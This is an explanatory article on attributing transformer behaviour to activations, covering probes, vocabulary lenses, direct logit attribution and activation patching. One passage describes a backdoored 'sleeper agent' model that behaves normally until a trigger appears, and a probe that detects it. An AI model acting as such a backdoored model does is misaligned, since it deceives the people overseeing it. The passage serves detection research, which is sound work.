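# Attributing transformer behaviour to internal activations: observational and causal evidence

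## What it means to attribute a behaviour to an activation

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, takes in text and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does by pointing to some of these numbers. They might claim, for instance, that a certain part of the network carries a person's name, or makes a chat model refuse a request. Such a claim is an attribution. Some attributions rest on recording activations and finding that they correlate with the output. Others rest on changing an activation and measuring the effect on the output. The two kinds of evidence support different conclusions, and both depend on choices researchers make before they measure anything.

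### One pass through a transformer

The model first splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, then adds a second vector that marks the token's position. Most newer models encode position later, inside the attention step, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026). Either way, the vector at each position is the starting value of the residual stream, which every later part of the network reads from and adds to.

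GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with two blocks. The attention block has 12 heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector from the residual stream and compares it with key vectors from that position and every earlier one. These comparisons produce weights that sum to one. The head uses the weights to sum value vectors from the same positions, transforms the result and adds it to the stream at the current position. The query and key matrices therefore determine which positions a head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it copies from them.

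The other block is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to get the vector that it adds back. The numbers that come out of the nonlinear function are the activations of the block's neurons. With *x* for the stream as it enters a layer, the whole layer amounts to two additions:

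x′ = x + (sum of the head outputs, computed from x)

x″ = x′ + (MLP output, computed from x′)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum.

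Since every component only adds to the stream, and the last multiplication is linear, the logits are a sum with one term per component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this sum in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. For GPT-2 small it has 157 terms, leaving constant biases aside: 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and the original embedding. The terms add up exactly only if one treats the last scaling factor as a constant, because the model rescales the stream before each block and again before the unembedding (layer normalisation). Each term also covers only what a component writes straight to the output. A head in layer 3 may matter mainly because a head in layer 9 reads what it wrote, and the layer 3 head's own term doesn't include that effect.

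### A sentence with two names

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification, a task so simple that it has become a standard test case. In the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject of the last clause and has already appeared twice. A model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They used only single-token names, so that the model could give the whole answer in one prediction.

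The usual score for this task is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when the model ranks "Mary" higher, and a difference of *d* makes "Mary" *e*^*d* times as probable as "John". Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

One reason to use the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" rather than the probability of "Mary" is that the difference excludes effects that raise both names equally. A head that makes every name more likely, because a name fits after "gave a drink to", raises both logits by the same amount and leaves their difference unchanged. The difference also suits the way components work, which is by adding to a running total. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit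 can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can mislead, because it also rises when the logit of "John" falls. If the model was favouring "John", a change that merely damages the model can therefore look like support for "Mary".

### Responsible, compared with what?

The question "Which activations are responsible for 'Mary'?" is too vague to answer. Some activations reflect that the text is in English, and others that a person is about to receive something. Disrupting any of these may well stop "Mary" from being the top prediction, but the question wasn't really about them.

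Philosophers ran into the same difficulty with ordinary causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) adapts an example from Fred Dretske in which Susan steals a bike from a shop with such tight security that any theft leads to an arrest. Stealing the bike caused her arrest if the alternative was buying it, but not if the alternative was stealing a canoe, since she would have been arrested for that too. On Jonathan Schaffer's view, a causal claim therefore has four places: *c* rather than *c\** caused *e* rather than *e\**.

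Attributions inside a transformer have the same four places, though papers often leave some of them unstated. The logit difference makes the contrast in the effect explicit by comparing "Mary" with "John". *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents, adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q should cite a cause that is present in the history of P and absent from that of Q. The explanation therefore depends on the choice of Q. The activations that put "Mary" ahead of "John" need not be the ones that put "Mary" ahead of "them", which would also complete the sentence. The contrast in the cause is between the value an activation had and some other value it might have had, and nothing in the network determines what that other value should be.

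### Three levels of causal question

Once the contrast is clear, we still need to decide what kind of evidence would settle the question. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes as seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers associations, such as whether customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Doing covers the effects of interventions, such as what happens to sales if the shop doubles the price. Imagining covers counterfactuals about a single past case, such as whether the aspirin stopped this headache.

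Evidence from a lower level is not enough to answer a question from a higher one. Sales records come from customers who faced the old price and may behave differently under the new one. Even a controlled trial leaves the counterfactual question open. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* notes that nobody can re-run the trial on the treated patients to see how they would have fared without the drug.

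Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the levels to refusal, where a chat model declines a request. At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, labels each by whether the model refused, and checks whether the activations at some layer predict the label. If they do, the researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the model uses this information. An earlier layer could encode a different concept that causes both the activations and the refusal.

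In an intervention, the researcher sets the activations at that layer to a chosen value, runs the rest of the network, and compares how often the model refuses with and without this change. A difference in the rate shows that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that this is the only refusal mechanism, since other routes through the network may produce the same behaviour, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

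For a single prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded, the counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. An answer applies only to that one pass through the network.

The word "counterfactual" can be confusing here. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses it for any activation value that a component would not naturally take on a given input. By that definition, most experiments at Pearl's middle level count as counterfactual.

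Unlike with patients, researchers can run a transformer on the same prompt as often as they like with one activation changed. Mueller also describes a network as a complete causal graph, one that fully explains how an input becomes an output. A re-run does seem to answer a question that is only about a raw activation on a particular prompt. But Joshi and colleagues hold that a true counterfactual also needs a model of what stays fixed when the activation changes, which the swap alone does not supply. Their caution matters most when the question is about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused had it recognised the request as harmful. Before a re-run can help, researchers have to know which activations amount to that recognition, and the available evidence may not single out one answer (the problem of identifiability).

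### The reference frame

Most of the causal evidence about transformers comes from interventions, and an intervention yields a number. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the standard formula for it, the indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here *x* is the prompt, *z* is the activation under study, and *m* is some measure of the output. The activation has the value *z*₁ when the model runs undisturbed, and the researcher replaces that value with *z*₂. The notation "do" marks a value that someone sets from outside. If the logit difference is 3.5 in the ordinary run and 1.5 with the replacement, the indirect effect is 2.

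The formula does not specify *z*₂, *m*, or how much of the network counts as one *z*. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found little consensus on such details, and papers tended to differ in how they altered the prompt and which measure they used. An attribution is relative to a set of choices, called its reference frame, which has four parts.

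- The reference value is the value that replaces the activation, or against which researchers measure its contribution. A head's output on the Mary sentence could give way to zero, to the head's average output over many sentences, or to its output on one other sentence. Zero sounds neutral, but Wang and colleagues call it arbitrary, because later parts of the network may depend on the usual average being there.
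- The contrast prompt is a second input that differs from the first in some chosen respect. If the second sentence has Mary give the drink, the names and their places stay the same and the comparison picks out activations that track who the indirect object is. If it has Alice and Bob in place of Mary and John, with the grammar unchanged, the comparison picks out activations that track which names occurred.
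- The output measure is the quantity whose change counts as the effect. GPT-2 small looks nearly perfect at the task if one asks whether it prefers the right name to the wrong one (99.3% of sentences), and much less so if one asks for the average probability of the right name (49%). In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), where the aim is to get the one right token, the same model manages 79.7%, though on a separate run of prompts.
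- The units are the pieces into which a researcher divides the activations, along with the coordinates that describe them. The information that "John" came up twice might lie along a direction that cuts across hundreds of neurons, in which case each neuron would seem to matter a little and the direction would seem to matter a lot.

These choices overlap. A contrast prompt often supplies the reference value as well, and even an average involves a contrast, which depends on the prompts being averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Averages over their original sentences would have kept the information that one name is repeated, which is part of what the model needs to solve the task.

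Purely observational methods also use a reference, though it is less visible. When researchers compare activations on refused and accepted prompts, their choice of prompts sets the contrast. Splitting the logits into a sum of 157 terms in effect compares each component with a version of itself that writes nothing, so the reference value is zero.

Once the frame is fixed, the indirect effect has a definite value that anyone with the model can compute. Two researchers who report different effects for the same head may both be right if they used different frames, and a claim that leaves out its frame is hard to check.

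### What people use attributions for

Zhang and colleagues organise their survey around locating the parts of a model behind a behaviour, altering those parts, and so improving the model. They cover uses including safety, bias and the management of what a model knows. If an attribution is wrong, or right only under narrow conditions, the later steps that rely on it will share that flaw.

How much this matters depends on the use. A monitor that checks activations for signs of trouble needs only an association, but the association must hold on inputs its builders never saw. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which classifiers trained on activations failed when the data shifted. Changing a model's weights to correct a fact requires more than an association, because it relies on the effect of an intervention. Joshi and colleagues also cite edits that stopped working when someone paraphrased the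 prompt.

Auditing probably requires the most from an attribution, since an auditor wants to know why a model behaved as it did and whether it will do so again. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a user's request. It may have refused because it represents the request as toxic, or because the request mentions a demographic group that often comes up in toxic text. The two explanations predict the same refusals on many test prompts, but they predict different behaviour on a harmless question about that group and on a harmful request that doesn't mention it.

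## Observational methods: probes, vocabulary lenses and output decomposition

An auditor who wants to explain that refusal can start by recording the model's activations on many requests, without changing the model. They can then look for a layer that separates toxic requests from harmless ones, or requests that mention the group from those that don't, and they may well find both. Whether either finding explains the refusal depends on what researchers can infer from the recordings, which varies with the method they use to read them.

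### Probes

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled inputs, saves the activation *h* at one layer and token position, and fits a small separate model that predicts the label from *h*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the linear version:

ŷ = g(W h + b)

The researcher fits *W* and *b* to the labelled examples and keeps the language model's weights fixed. The function *g* is a softmax if the label is a category and the identity if it is a number. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on held-out examples.

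For the Mary and John sentences, the label could be whether the first or the second name occurs again. If a linear probe can predict this label from the residual stream at the last word, the information is present there and a weighted sum can recover it. If the probe fails, the information might be missing, or extracting it might require a probe with hidden layers.

Some probes are built by subtracting one average activation from another. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 example in which MacDiarmid and colleagues probed a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. They recorded activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. The dot product of this direction with a new activation gave a score for flagging triggered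 prompts. The score ranked triggered prompts above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time, although the examples used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

That result is impressive for a detector, but it is weaker evidence about how the model represents danger, because MacDiarmid and colleagues thought the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

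High accuracy can also come from the probe itself. A flexible enough probe can memorise arbitrary labels, so in 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks as a baseline. Researchers give the inputs random labels, train the same kind of probe on those, and compute

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy but also reaches 90% on the random labels. Its selectivity is only 5 percentage points, and much of its accuracy could come from memorisation. Voita and Titov suggested in 2020 that researchers also consider the probe's complexity, so that a property counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

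Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That seems slightly too generous. Word frequency correlates with part of speech, as they note, so a probe that had learned to detect frequency would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. It would have high selectivity despite having found the wrong property. Control tasks guard against memorisation, but researchers need other checks for confounding.

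### A perfect predictor with no effect

Even a probe that has found the right property can mislead. Imagine a tiny network whose input *c* is +1 when Mary should receive the drink and −1 when John should. The network copies *c* into two hidden activations and computes its logit difference *y* from one of them:

a = c, b = c, y = 3b

On every input, *y* equals 3*a*, so a probe on *a* predicts the output perfectly. If we set *a* to −1 on a sentence with *c* = 1, *b* is still 1, so the output is still 3. Setting *b* to −1 instead would change the output to −3. The input is a common cause of *a* and *y*, so they are correlated, but no later computation uses *a*.

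More data would not help, because *a* and *b* have the same value on every input. A control task would not help either, because a probe on *a* would fail on random labels and so appear selective. In a network this small, one could inspect the weights and see that *a* does not affect the output, but a language model has far too many paths to check this way.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which a network adds three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. One part of its hidden layer encodes *i* + *j* perfectly and another encodes *k* perfectly, but the output comes entirely from a third part. Probes would find both *i* + *j* and *k*, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third, as a person might.

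Trained networks can also carry unused information for more ordinary reasons. For example, something an early layer computed may remain in the residual stream after the layers that needed it have finished. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a case from a recurrent puzzle-solving network, where the directions that linear probes found had no special causal importance.

### Splitting the output among components

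Direct logit attribution starts from the output instead of from a label. It uses the fact that the final residual stream is a sum of what the components wrote. A researcher runs the model once and saves each component's write at the last position, along with the scale that the final normalisation used. For a component that wrote the vector *o*, the score is

DLA = [γ × (o − mean of o) / σ] · (u_Mary − u_John)

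Here σ is the saved scale, γ is a learned multiplier for each coordinate, and *u* is a token's unembedding vector. A positive score means that the component's output pointed towards "Mary" and away from "John".

The scores can be split further, because once the attention weights are known, an attention block's output is a sum with one term per earlier position. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, used this to trace logit differences back to input words. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small prefers "has" to "have" by 3.1 logits, and their method attributed this preference to "report", the singular noun that governs the verb. Across several grammatical tasks, the method's top-ranked words matched the grammatically relevant ones better than those of gradient-based scores did. But that test measures how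 well the rankings match English grammar, and a model might reach the right verb in some other way.

Their equations leave out the final normalisation, the step that prevents the terms from strictly adding up. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and normalisation divides it by its length. One component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4), so the stream is (3, 4) and its length is 5. If the token's logit is the first number after scaling, it equals 3/5, or 0.6. With the scale held at 5, the first component contributes 0.6 and the second contributes 0, which add up to the logit.

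Removing the second component changes the stream to (3, 0), which reduces its length to 3 and raises the logit to 1. The second component had therefore been lowering the logit by 0.4 by making the stream longer, even though its score is 0. Removing the first component instead lowers the logit by 0.6. The two true effects, 0.6 and −0.4, add up to 0.2, not the original logit of 0.6.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream of GPT-2 small, recomputed the normalisation scale, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct logit attribution. Over 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49% of the average true effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%). The error was zero in a version of the model where they had replaced each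 normalisation scale with a constant, retraining briefly after each replacement.

The 49% figure is for a single token's logit. The error should be smaller for the difference between two similar logits, because a change of scale moves both by similar amounts.

### Writes that later layers erase

These scores use zero as their baseline, so a head that wrote the same vector on every prompt could get a large score for "Mary" each time, even though its output would carry no information about who received the drink.

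In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) tracked how much of one first-layer head's output remained in the residual stream at each later point in GELU-4L, a four-layer model. Nearly all of it remained until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in roughly the opposite direction and removed about 90% of it. When the researchers prevented those six heads from reading the first-layer head's output, most of the erasure stopped.

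When one component writes information and a later one removes it, direct logit attribution counts both as contributions to the prediction. The total is right, but the scores for individual heads can be very misleading. Janiak and colleagues wrote a prompt about something in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the", for which the model predicted "bottom". The first-layer head received substantial credit for raising "bottom" over "top". They then replaced that head's input with unrelated text 300 times, and its score hardly changed, so the head was not using the text about the cupboard. The scores of four other high-scoring heads changed a great deal when their inputs did, as one would hope.

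This is one head in one small model, and it isn't clear how common such erasure is elsewhere. Even without erasure, the scores leave out any effect that passes through later layers.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

One can apply the same projection to the whole residual stream partway through the model. This is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. For the stream *h* after layer ℓ, it computes

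logits at layer ℓ = W_U · norm(h)

where *W*_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped all its remaining layers. Apart from the scaling, it is a running total of the direct logit attributions up to that layer.

*Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OLMo3-7B, an open model with 32 layers. After "A review of Boulter's performance in The", the model's top prediction is "Guardian", with "Times" second. The researchers applied the logit lens to every fourth layer, and "Guardian" first appeared at layer 24. Before that, the lens returned mostly fragments of words.

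The model's prediction may not have settled on a newspaper before layer 24, or the lens may have decoded the earlier layers incorrectly, since it assumes that they use the same coordinates as the last one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence against this assumption. The statistics of the residual stream differ more between layers that are further apart, and the lens is unreliable in early layers and biased towards some tokens. It fails altogether on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

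The tuned lens, from Belrose and colleagues, tries to correct the mismatch by learning a translation for each layer:

logits at layer ℓ = W_U (A h + b)

Training adjusts *A* and *b* to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted distribution and the model's final one. The tuned lens is therefore a kind of probe, with the model's own output as the label, and it has the same problem of common causes as other probes. In the tiny network above, a tuned lens on *a* would learn to multiply it by 3 and would reproduce the output perfectly. Barez and colleagues raise the related worry that a lens trained to match the final answer may skip the intermediate steps researchers hoped to see.

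### The Jacobian lens

In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a lens that relies on derivatives. The Jacobian of the final stream with respect to an earlier activation is a matrix that records how much each number in the final stream would move if each number in the activation moved slightly. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, write the lens as

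J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

The average covers prompts, positions *t*, and every position *t*′ from *t* onwards. Researchers compute *J* once for each layer and can then apply it to any activation. Computing it takes one backward pass per dimension of the stream for every prompt, which requires a lot of compute for a large model.

Because the average includes later positions, a token can rank highly without being likely to come next. *Silent Alarm* (2026) treats the result as content that the model could put into words later, and warns against reading it as a next-token prediction. For example, a model that reads "Michael Jordan" may retrieve "basketball" well before that word is likely to come next.

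The Jacobian lens has features of both observational and interventional methods. Its matrix contains causal information because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny intervention. But the matrix is an average over other prompts, and applying it to a new activation doesn't test what that activation does on the current prompt.

Why should derivatives work better than the regression in a tuned lens? *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* suggests that regression picks up associated ideas which later layers have yet to compute, whereas a derivative captures what is already in the activation. Yan and colleagues prove a result that seems at first to contradict this. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear regression:

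average Jacobian = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

Here *f* maps the activation to the average of the final streams that follow it. The two views are compatible because the theorem treats the final stream as a function of that one activation. In a transformer, the final stream also depends on activations at other positions, many of which share causes with the first. A regression includes the influence of these other activations, which a derivative holds fixed. In the tiny network, regressing *y* on *a* gives a slope of 3, but the derivative is correctly zero.

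The average also obscures variation between position pairs. On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total sensitivity. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or a near neighbour, and others involved a few positions that influenced, or depended on, many others. Intermediate concepts were easier to read with a lens built from only the most sensitive 10% to 20% of positions. Their analysis also gives a reason why the lens works less well in early layers. With more layers remaining, a single linear map is a worse approximation, and the activations are further from Gaussian.

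Like the other lenses, the Jacobian lens can show only single tokens. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model presumably has to represent "black hole" first, but the lens could show only "black", ranked eighth. Their method uses such tokens to propose whole phrases, then scores each phrase against the activation. On 2,400 questions with an unstated intermediate concept, averaged over five models, the method ranked the right phrase in the top ten 37% of the time with the Jacobian lens and 55% with the R-lens, another recent lens.

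### Does the Jacobian lens replicate?

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports successfully replicating several of the original experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens built from only 25 short prompts. Some of what the lens showed depended on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", and these appeared on ambiguous lines, for instance just after a line of verse that looked like prose. The reviewer suspects that models with English vocabularies represent something similar, but a lens would have no single token to show it. The reviewer recommends the lens for generating hypotheses but is more doubtful about using it to confirm them, expecting both misses and false positives.

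In an independent attempt on GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 medium, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers and roughly the same at the other. Fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first positions of each sequence, where activations can be unusually large, improved its typical early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer. The implementation seems to have been sound, since it reproduced the logit lens exactly when *J* was replaced with the identity matrix, and its derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the network.

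There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The largest model had 355 million parameters, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The main test also used the next token as its target, which isn't what the Jacobian lens is meant to show. But that mismatch doesn't fully explain the result, because the Jacobian lens also did worse in a second test that looked up to five tokens further ahead. The Jacobian lens therefore doesn't improve on the logit lens in every model, and the successful replication on a much larger model doesn't establish at what size, or in which kinds of model, it begins to help.

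### A limit on every fixed lens

All of these lenses share a restriction. For the Jacobian lens, Gong and colleagues show that a token's rank depends only on the dot product of the activation with one direction, which is the same for every prompt. Gu and colleagues argue that this limits how closely such a lens can approximate the model, however well researchers fit it.

They begin with the direction that the model itself uses. At a given activation, this is the gradient of a token's logit, after subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. The gradient shows which small change to the activation would raise that token's logit fastest. It depends on the context, because the remaining layers attend to the earlier words. Call the gradients for one token in *m* different contexts *b*₁ to *b*_m, each scaled to length 1, and let *r* be the lens's fixed direction, also of length 1. The average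 cosine between *r* and the gradients is

(1/m) Σ r·bᵢ = r·b̄ ≤ |b̄|

where *b̄* is the mean of the gradients. The best possible *r* points along *b̄*, and even that one achieves only |*b̄*|. The length of the mean depends on how well the gradients agree with one another:

|b̄|² = 1/m + (1 − 1/m) κ

Here κ is the average cosine between gradients from different contexts. With many contexts the first term vanishes, and the ceiling becomes √κ. A fixed lens could match the gradients perfectly if they all pointed the same way, but no single direction could be close to more than a few of them if they were all at right angles.

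Halfway through the network, the measured ceiling for any fixed direction was 0.30 in SmolLM3-3B and 0.35 in OLMo3-7B. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens did worse. After layer 16 of OLMo3-7B, their directions were on average 75 and 77 degrees from the model's own, respectively. Part of the Jacobian lens's shortfall reflects its different target, because the gradients here concern only the next token.

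It limits only directions, though, so a tuned lens could still predict the output well from features that correlate with the output. Gu and colleagues left the tuned lens out of their comparison because its training target was the quantity they used for scoring.

### Lexical reference frames

They instead pass the activation through the model's own remaining layers, with simplified attention. In a frame of order 0, the activation goes through these layers without access to earlier positions. A linear formula predicts each attention block's typical output from the block's input, and this prediction replaces the actual output. In a frame of order 1, the activation attends to the earlier positions as usual, but the activations at those positions are computed by the order-0 method. Each further order restores another round of attention. With no limit on the rounds, the frame is the full model,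 so its reading at every layer is the model's final output.

In both models, the order-1 frame's directions at mid-depth had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the model's own directions. In the newspaper example, the frame showed "Guardian" at layer 16, while the Jacobian lens did not show it until layer 20. At layer 12, the frame's top token was "Times", which the model eventually ranked second.

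Gu and colleagues also tested the frames as a method of attribution. To get a reference effect, they removed what a layer had written at one position, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the change in the predicted token's logit. They checked how well each method's scores correlated with these effects. Each cell in the table gives averages over layers, first for SmolLM3-3B and then for OLMo3-7B.

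| Method | KL divergence from the model's output (nats) | Agreement with the model's top token | Correlation with the effect of removing a layer's write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 29.06 / 5.66 | 4% / 15% | 0.08 / 0.14 |
| Jacobian lens | 7.51 / 6.19 | 14% / 13% | 0.12 / 0.15 |
| Order-0 frame | 0.87 / 0.93 | 64% / 64% | – |
| Order-1 frame | 0.16 / 0.15 | 86% / 86% | 0.88 / 0.90 |

The logit lens scores here amount to direct logit attribution, so their low correlations suggest that the direct path to the output is a small part of what a layer does. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of interventions, reached correlations of 0.62 and 0.68. It nearly matched the order-1 frame for attention blocks but did much worse for MLP blocks, whose effects are less proportional to the size of what they write to the residual stream.

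The order-1 frame scores a layer by subtracting the layer's write and recomputing the later layers with and without it. This is an intervention on a simplified copy of the model, so the high correlation does not show that observation alone recovered the causal effects. It shows that the copy responds to removals much as the original does, which is useful but less surprising. The reference effect also comes from an ablation, which uses zero as the replacement value, and a different replacement might give the layers different effects. Gu and colleagues tested two models of at most 7 billion parameters, mostly on passages of 128 tokens, so it is still unknown how the frames behave in larger models.

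The close match with the output also has a drawback. If a method carries out most of the remaining computation, its reading may reflect what the model is going to do more than what the activation already contains. The order-0 frame stays closer to the activation itself but matches the output less well.

### Attention weights

Attention weights are the easiest activations to read because they directly show which positions a head drew from. Early studies found heads that linked verbs to their objects or pronouns to the people they referred to, and researchers began to treat the weights as explanations. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the criticism this practice drew in 2019. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily attended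 words often changed the prediction little, while removing words with low weights sometimes changed it a lot.

The way attention works helps explain these results. An attention weight doesn't show what the head copies from a position or whether a later layer uses it. By the middle layers, the residual stream at the word "John" also holds information from earlier words, so a head that attends to that position isn't necessarily using the name.

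Kadem and Zheng credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with the distinction that largely settled the dispute, between plausible explanations, which make sense to people, and faithful ones, which describe what the model actually does. Attention maps are often plausible, and researchers still use them to form hypotheses, but showing that a pattern is faithful requires an intervention. Jacovi and Goldberg turned this into tests in 2020. If an explanation is faithful, removing the parts it identifies as important should damage the model's performance, and removing the rest should not.

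Those tests work best when components act independently. If two heads do the same job, removing either one alone may have almost no effect, so both will look unimportant until someone removes them together.

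## Interventions: ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether the rest of the network uses a head's output by changing that output and checking whether the prediction changes. Such tests can miss real causes, mostly because of the kind of redundancy just described.

### Overwriting one activation

Suppose we want to know whether head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) helps the model choose "Mary". The base prompt is "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The source prompt is the same except that Mary gives the drink, so the right answer becomes "John". Activation patching then takes four steps:

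1. Run the model on the source prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the base prompt as usual, up to head 9.9.
3. Overwrite that head's output at the last word with the saved one, and let the later layers compute from the altered residual stream.
4. Compare the logit difference with its value in an undisturbed base run.

If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.5, the patch has an effect of −1. Researchers usually repeat this for every head, or for every layer and position, to see where the large effects are.

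Ablation follows the same steps, except that the replacement is zero or an average, so there is no matched source prompt. In resample ablation, a variant, the replacement comes from a run on other, often unrelated, text. Ablation removes everything the head contributes, including anything unrelated to names, while patching changes only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in most situations for this reason.

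### Total, direct and indirect effects

A change to one head can reach the output by several routes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define three effects that separate them:

- The total effect is the change in the output when the researcher alters an activation and everything after it recomputes.
- The direct effect is the change when the researcher alters the activation but holds all the others at their original values, so that only the head's own write to the final residual stream differs.
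- The indirect effect is the change when the activation keeps its original value but the later ones take the values they would have had after the alteration.

For example, suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later MLP block adds another 1 in response to the head's output. Zeroing the head has a total effect of −3, of which −2 is direct and −1 is indirect. In a transformer, the direct and indirect effects would always sum to the total effect if it weren't for the final normalisation.

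The formula for the "indirect effect" in the first section describes what McGrath and colleagues call the total effect. The first name fits because the formula measures how changing the prompt affects the output indirectly, through the activation. It is also the activation's total effect, since it includes everything the activation does to the output.

Under these definitions, a component's direct logit attribution score is the sign-reversed direct effect of zeroing it, provided that the normalisation scale stays fixed. Only activations at the last position can have a direct effect, since those at earlier positions have to pass through an attention head first.

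Path patching isolates a single route, for instance from head A to head B. The researcher changes A's output, holds the other heads at their base-run outputs, and records what B would receive. In another run, B gets this altered input and everything after B computes as normal. This can show whether A acts only through B, or acts on the output directly while B reads and amplifies its signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

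### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) presented causal tracing, the best-known early use of patching, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to know where a model recalls facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. In a clean run on the prompt, the model predicts "Seattle". In a corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong. In a third run, they keep the noise but restore one activation to its clean value. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activation carried information that the model could use to answer.

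Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, but restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. As expected, activations in the last layers at the last word, just before the prediction, were also important.

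Meng and colleagues further tested the role of the MLP blocks by restoring the residual stream while keeping that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring it at the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring it at higher layers helped about as much as before. The middle MLP blocks therefore seem to turn a representation of the name into facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence.

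The residual stream at layer 15 already contains the outputs of earlier layers, so the effects of restoring different layers overlap, and the recovered percentages are not shares of a whole.

### The circuit for "Mary"

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits on the two-name task. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change affect the logits only directly. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so those two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

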